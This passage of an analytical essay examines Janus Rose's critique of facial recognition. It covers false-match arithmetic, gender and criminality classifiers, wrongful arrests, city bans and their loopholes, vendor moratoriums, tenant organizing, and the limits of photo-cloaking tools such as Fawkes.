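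She concludes from this that even a system that is correct "100 percent of the time" can be used disproportionately against marginalized people, protesters and anyone else the state considers a threat. The siege of Derrick Ingram's apartment fits this conclusion, since the police had found the man they were looking for.

NIST's guide supports the second step. It estimates the number of false matches by multiplying three factors: who gets searched, how often the software confuses members of each group, and who is in the gallery. Only the second is a property of the software. If police arrest Black people more often, a mugshot gallery will hold more Black faces, and a search for a Black suspect will have more chances to produce a false match even if the software treats every group alike. Equal error rates in a laboratory would therefore not guarantee equal numbers of false matches in practice,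 though this arithmetic doesn't commit NIST to Rose's politics.

### Gender and criminality

Rose's two other main examples are programs that guess what kind of person someone is. The word "ideology" suits them better than it suits face search, because there is a correct answer to whether two pictures show the same person.

Automated gender recognition usually classifies people as either male or female. In 2018 Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher, examined how academic papers on the technology treated gender. Rose reports that 95 percent treated it as binary and 72 percent assumed that it could not change from the sex assigned at birth. These figures describe researchers' assumptions, not how often the software misgenders trans people or how many agencies use it. Better training data could not fix the binary assumption, because a program that can only output "male" or "female"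 has no correct output for a nonbinary person. Keyes concluded that designers should not build or deploy the technology.

NIST's tests also cannot show whether police searches make more mistakes with trans people's faces, because they sort everyone into two sexes. About 0.2 percent of the people in one gallery had photographs listed under both, which NIST suggests may be due to a change in self-reported sex or a typing error.

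The other example is the 2020 paper that claimed to predict criminality from a face with "80 percent accuracy" and "no racial bias". Experts challenged what that accuracy measures in a letter that VICE reported had more than 1,000 signatures (Rose's essay says thousands). Such a program learns what a criminal looks like from court and arrest records, which reflect whom police chose to arrest and how judges chose to rule. It can score well by reproducing those choices. Even a finding of "no racial bias" would mean little if it came from checking the program against the same records.

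An accuracy of 80 percent would be unimpressive even if the records were perfect. Suppose that one person in 100 will commit a crime, and that the program correctly classifies 80 percent of future offenders and 80 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 8 of the 10 future offenders and 198 innocent people, so about 96 percent of those flagged would be innocent.

The letter asked the publisher, Springer, to withdraw the paper, condemn the method and promise not to publish similar work. Audrey Beard, one of the letter's organizers, argued that criminal justice data is "inherently racist" and that no unbiased version of the system is possible. The objection needs only the weaker claim that arrests and convictions are an uneven sample of the crimes people commit. Springer Nature rejected the paper, but that doesn't establish that the letter was the reason.

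### Harm that has already happened

Rose builds her case mainly on past events. She names Ingram at the start, then turns to the arrest in Miami and later the one in Detroit. She asks readers to look at software that police, landlords and employers already use.

Rose does look ahead in two passages. One describes a proposed federal rule under which homeless shelters would identify trans women by features such as height and facial hair. She says automating this would be "trivial" but doesn't report that any shelter had tried. In the other, she writes that police requests for footage of protest crowds had raised fears of face searches. NYPD records that Amnesty published five years later make that fear look reasonable, since officers had searched for a protester because of a social media post. A few arrests are enough to show that a harm is real, but not how common it is.

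### What better software would change

I would not want to tell Robert Williams that accuracy is a distraction.

A search that correctly returned nobody would have spared him an arrest in front of his daughters and Kimberlee Williams six months in jail. Accuracy therefore matters, but Rose's argument shows that it is not enough. Better software makes things worse for a protester whom police have no good reason to look for, because it makes the protester easier to find.

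Defenders of the technology often blame the police instead. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls police bias and bad protocol the root problems, and notes that the top-ranked software shows very small differences between groups in recent tests. Craig's remark about sloppy work supports the same view. Rose could accept most of this, since she also sees the institution as the problem, but she and the defenders disagree about whether better procedures can fix it.

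One commentator quoted by the Federation of American Scientists calls it "stunningly easy" to write rules that remove most of the risk, such as requiring additional confirmation of a match. The Federation is doubtful. The software tends to fail on difficult faces, which people also misidentify, and people are worse at recognizing faces of other races than their own. Under New York's detailed rules, a specialist unit reviews the image and the results, and a match counts only as a lead. Police there still arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, after the victim picked him out of a photo lineup. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

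Detroit offers some evidence on the other side. The city's settlement with Robert Williams bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. All three Detroit arrests on the ACLU's list came before the settlement. The list is incomplete and the period is short, so this is only mildly encouraging.

Rose's essay also leaves out what police would lose without the technology. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children uses a facial recognition tool to find trafficked children, and in 2023 it worked with the FBI to identify or arrest 68 trafficking suspects. Any case for a ban has to weigh the harm to such investigations, even if other methods could have solved some of them.

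Rose's central point, that a flawless system can still serve a bad purpose, also applies to fingerprint databases and phone records, which few people want to abolish. It supports limits on whom police may search for, and why. A ban would impose such limits, but so would requiring a warrant or restricting searches to a short list of serious crimes, if police obeyed those rules. Someone who prefers a ban must also believe that police will break the rules or that courts will not enforce them. The New York protest searches and the Florence lawsuit give that belief some support, but it rests on the record of particular departments, and Rose's argument about accuracy cannot establish it.

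## Bans, company pauses and other forms of resistance

Rose mentions bans in only one sentence of her essay, where she writes that the 2020 protests had revived efforts to outlaw facial recognition and predictive policing. She writes more about sabotage and about people who refuse to build or sell such software, and she does not expect any single method to be enough. Meredith Whittaker told her it was "a 'try everything' situation". People have since tried most of these methods and have repeatedly found that a rule or promise that binds one organization leaves another free to run the search.

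### What a city ban covers

Madison, Wisconsin, banned facial recognition in December 2020 by a vote of 17 to 2. The ordinance bars city agencies from using the technology or "information derived from a face surveillance system", according to IAPP. Without the second restriction, police could ask someone else to run a search and then act on the result. The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020) describes a divisive debate that ended with an exemption that lets police use the technology to find trafficking victims, sexually exploited children and missing children.

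*Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*, published by The Markup in early 2021, reviewed 17 bans. In six of the 17 cities, officials said police could still get facial recognition results from somebody else. A Madison police spokesperson said officers could use results from businesses, a looser reading of the city's ordinance than its wording suggests. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that another government body runs. Ricky Burgess, a council member there, voted for it under protest and told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition."

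Police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, said they could accept facial recognition results from other law enforcement agencies but not from businesses. In neighboring Northampton, the police chief said the department could accept results from either. Chad Marlow of the ACLU replied that Northampton's law forbids the city to spend any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and contains no exemptions.

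In 2020, police in San Francisco, the first city to pass a ban on facial recognition, circulated a photograph of a suspect. A regional intelligence center that the ban doesn't cover ran its own face search and sent back a name. City officials objected. The police said that several officers had already recognized the man, and that the department would not use an identification obtained this way in future.

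Portland, Oregon, went furthest by applying its ban to restaurants, shops and other private places open to the public. That removes one outside source of facial recognition results, though businesses may still use the technology where another law requires it. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city over the measure.

Facial recognition bans also leave police other ways to track people. In May 2025, James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review that some American police departments were using Track, a product from the video analytics company Veritone that follows people through footage by their build, clothing, hair and accessories. Most bans don't cover Track because it doesn't analyze faces. It can't identify a stranger by itself, but it can show where else cameras recorded someone police have already identified.

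### The fire marshal and the student

New York City has no ban on police face searches, but an internal police department policy limits them to arrest and parole photographs unless a senior official approves an exception. In June 2024, a fire marshal with access to Clearview ran a search that the policy did not allow detectives to run.

Police were looking for a pro-Palestinian protester who had allegedly thrown an object at a student at Columbia University that April. Their own search had failed, so they published a wanted notice. The marshal ran the picture through the fire department's Clearview account, found a young man in photographs of a high school graduation, and later gave police his driver's license photo, which they could not have obtained without a court order or subpoena. Police digitally altered the length of the neck in that photo, which prosecutors could not explain, and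 the accuser then picked it out of a lineup. Judge Valentina Morales described these events in her June 2025 decision, published by FindLaw as *The People of the State of New York, v. Zuhdi A*, and found that the steps "clearly contravene official NYPD policy".

She dismissed the case for a different reason. The prosecution had failed to obtain and hand over evidence, including the fire department's records, and so had taken 187 days when the limit was 183. If prosecutors had been quicker, the breach of policy might not have affected their case. *NYPD Bypassed Facial Recognition Ban to ID Pro-Palestinian Student Protester* (Maldonado, 2025) brought the case to wider attention, but the "ban" in the headline was the NYPD's own rule.

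The student, Zuhdi Ahmed, had not known that pictures of his graduation were online. His lawyers then sued the fire department for its records on facial recognition. Legal Aid Society's *LAS Sues FDNY Over Failure to Release Facial Recognition Records* announces the suit and renews their call for a state ban on police use. A statute would at least be easier for a judge to enforce than an internal policy. But it would have to cover every agency with police powers, since fire marshals in New York are legally police officers.

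### Repeals, and the argument from serious crime

Several governments soon ended or loosened their bans. Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, reported that Virginia would end its ban on local police use that July, a year after approving it. Vermont had loosened a near-total ban to allow investigations of child sex crimes.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local newsroom revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. Homicide reports then rose 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two. Shaun Ferguson, the police superintendent, said technology was "needed to solve these crimes". In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request face searches when investigating violent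 crime, according to POLICE Magazine (2022).

Ferguson's figure shows that the city had an urgent problem, but not that face searches would help. Politico later reviewed the department's requests from October 2022 to August 2023 and reported that most had failed to identify a suspect and nearly all had concerned Black people. One department's first year is a small sample, but a council should want this kind of evidence before it repeals a ban, and the New Orleans council did not yet have it when it voted.

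Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, cited the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol as a reason to keep facial recognition, and Miami police assigned two detectives to run rioters' faces through Clearview. Anyone who objects to face searches of Black Lives Matter protesters has to decide whether they also object to searches of the rioters. Miami's policy on protests would treat both crowds alike, but its weakness is that police decide who counts as peaceful.

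An exemption for listed crimes, like Madison's, partly answers the police argument. Mohammad Tajsar, an ACLU lawyer in Southern California, warned The Markup against any such concession: "If you create a carve-out for the cops, they will take it." His warning applies more strongly to Pittsburgh, whose exemption for other agencies' databases can make the whole ban ineffective because it restricts only who runs the search. Madison's exemption at least limits what police may search for, such as missing children.

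### New Orleans and Milwaukee since 2025

New Orleans now has live facial recognition, which is more powerful than the searches its council debated. It compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and can follow one person around a city. Project NOLA, a private nonprofit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, added it to its camera network in 2022. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) reported that about 200 cameras had the technology and that the watchlist held roughly 250 people. Police agencies are seeking some of these people, and Lagarde chose others because they seemed to be involved in serious crime.

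In April 2025, Anne Kirkpatrick, who succeeded Ferguson, stopped officers from receiving the live alerts because they might break the city's ordinance, but she still wants them. In July she told council members that everyone had seen the benefit, Biometric Update reported, and cited the New Year's Day attack on Bourbon Street and a jail escape in May, when Project NOLA used facial recognition to track one of the ten escaped inmates. Finding escaped prisoners is among the technology's best uses. But the escape came a month after Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts, which suggests the suspension did not change much. Lagarde says he continues to send police "unsolicited" tips.

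Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a public one because hosts can unplug their cameras, though the people walking underneath cannot. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called the arrangement a "shell game" that could let police avoid the warrant they would need to track someone continuously themselves. A proposal to regulate the partnership stalled, as did talk of a city-run system. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said people feared that federal or state authorities would take over a public network, and concluded, "I think we've defaulted to a private model." The cameras were still scanning the French Quarter in the summer of 2026, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*.

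Jannene (2025) reported that Milwaukee police had planned to give the company Biometrica 2.5 million mugshots in exchange for free use of its software. At a public hearing in February 2026, the department's leaders disclosed that they had kept using facial recognition while its policy on the technology was still a draft, according to Wisconsin Examiner's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026). The department then halted all use.

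The Milwaukee Police Department said it would "voluntarily issue a moratorium" on facial recognition, Jannene (2026) reported in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, though headlines called this a ban. Wisconsin law lets the police chief set department policy, and the city council needs ten of its 15 votes to overrule it, according to FOX6 News' *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. So the chief could presumably end the moratorium as easily as the department began it. The police association wants a policy that protects civil liberties but lets officers keep "the tools necessary to safeguard our city".

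### The companies that paused

In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd, IBM withdrew its general-purpose facial recognition product, and Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, Rekognition. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police "until there is a strong national law grounded in human rights". Rose credits the protests with these decisions and adds that not every company will give in to pressure.

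Most facial recognition companies did not pause their work with police. Clearview, NEC, Cognitec, Ayonix and iOmniscient all intended to continue, according to CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face*. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, described the three companies that had paused as "not very significant players" in this market. None of the three would say how many police departments had used its software, MediaJustice noted, so outsiders could not tell how much the pauses had affected the companies or the police.

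Motherboard put the question to the rest of the industry. It asked whether police used their technology, whether they supported the Black Lives Matter protests and whether they would stop developing facial recognition. A later Motherboard article gave the number of companies as 45, but the survey that VICE published lists 43 organizations, four of them federal agencies. Only six answered, and none of the six promised to stop. (Rose probably didn't conduct the survey. It has no byline, and one company addressed its reply to "Kevin".)

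Among those that replied, AnyVision said police should use facial recognition because it is easier to train bias out of code than out of people. Innovatrics, a Slovak company, said its staff had joined Black Lives Matter demonstrations in Bratislava and that its software had helped people in many African countries to vote. Immigration and Customs Enforcement said it did not "routinely" use facial recognition for civil immigration enforcement, but five years later its agents were scanning faces in the street.

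Amazon's moratorium was due to expire in June 2021. IAPP reported that 44 civil rights groups had asked the company to make it permanent, but Amazon extended it indefinitely instead. Microsoft's condition looks far from being met, since federal law still did not specifically address police use of live facial recognition in December 2025. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a $69.8 million contract for a British government biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment, which covered only "general purpose" products and mass surveillance.

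### Refusing to do the work

Rose hopes for more from the people who make the technology. She compares their refusal to work on harmful projects to the way anti-fascist activists have de-platformed neo-Nazis. By withholding their labor, academics and engineers can deny these projects the legitimacy and code they need. Her examples include the letter against the criminality paper; No Tech For ICE, a campaign that links large technology companies' products to the treatment of immigrants; and engineers who signed pledges or deleted code so that federal agencies could not use it.

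The comparison works best when a project depends on one gatekeeper, as a paper depends on its publisher. A police department can change suppliers, and Gartner counted more than 80 vendors of facial recognition or verification worldwide in 2019. Ayonix, a minor firm in the US market, claimed 60 to 70 police contracts and called departments "good customers". An engineer who quits over such a contract may be right to do so, but will probably not stop the sale. Whittaker spoke to Rose of a "robust market for magical tools", and somebody will meet that demand as long as it exists.

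### Tenants

The Brooklyn tenants who kept their key fobs were harder for their landlord to replace than the engineers were for their employer. They lived in Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-stabilized complex, and they filed a complaint with the state housing agency as well as protesting. Tenants at Knickerbocker Village, on Manhattan's Lower East Side, defeated a similar plan.

Organizers then tried to spread the tactic. According to Métropolitiques, the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, the AI Now Institute, a Brownsville tenants' group and a media collective produced Landlord Tech Watch, the map of surveillance in rented housing. The map mattered because tenants can't object to a system they don't know about, and landlords had published little. Erin McElroy, one of the organizers, told VICE that the ultimate goal was to organize tenants across multiple buildings. Rose's signed essay doesn't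 mention the tenants' campaigns.

Victories in two developments did not resolve the issue citywide. New York's 2021 Tenant Data Privacy Act requires landlords who use biometric entry systems to publish privacy and data retention policies, but VICE noted that it does not require tenants' consent. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) reports that by August 2026 face and voice scans were appearing at both homes and businesses, and advocates for immigrants were backing new bills to restrict them.

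### Hiding a face

People with no council, employer or landlord to pressure can try to corrupt the data that facial recognition companies collect. Fawkes, a free program that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2020, makes tiny changes to a photograph before its owner posts it. The face looks the same to people, but the changes cause software to compute a misleading faceprint. If a company scrapes only altered pictures of someone, its gallery holds the wrong faceprint for them, and an ordinary photograph taken later in the street should fail to match.

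Rose liked the idea, comparing it to kicking sand in the eyes of the surveillance state, but expected it to have a short "shelf life". She thought researchers would train their systems to work around the changes, and called the contest "a cat-and-mouse game".

Rose was right that the protection would not last. Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). They found that a company could train a system to resist the alterations or simply wait for newer software, which defeated the protection on old pictures without any special effort. The contest is more lopsided than Rose's cat-and-mouse phrase suggests, because nobody can re-alter a photograph that a company has already copied, so each picture has to fool every future system.

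Rose returned to self-defense in *A 'Self-Doxing' Rave Helps Trans People Stay Safe Online*, which 404 Media published on April 8, 2026. The article describes a free workshop with DJs in Queens, held on Trans Day of Visibility. Doxing means publishing someone's private information, and people at the workshop searched for their own old addresses, leaked passwords, selfies and deadnames (the names trans people were given before they transitioned). They then asked websites to remove what they had found. Rose found a forgotten MySpace page and some data brokers with the wrong details about her.

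The organizer, Imani Thompson, worried most about appeals for money, which may combine a person's face and name with their transition status, location and immigration status. She advised people to take these posts down once they had received help. Rose connects the risk to new laws in states such as Kansas, which promises rewards to people who feel "aggrieved" by someone they think is trans in a bathroom. She writes that facial recognition makes these laws especially dangerous because it can identify a stranger almost instantly.

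Removing a photo is more reliable than disguising it, because even better software can't match a photo it never receives. But removal doesn't affect copies a company has already made, mugshots or license photos, and people can only take down photos they know about. Even if Zuhdi Ahmed had removed the photos from all his own accounts, the fire marshal would still have found pictures of his graduation.
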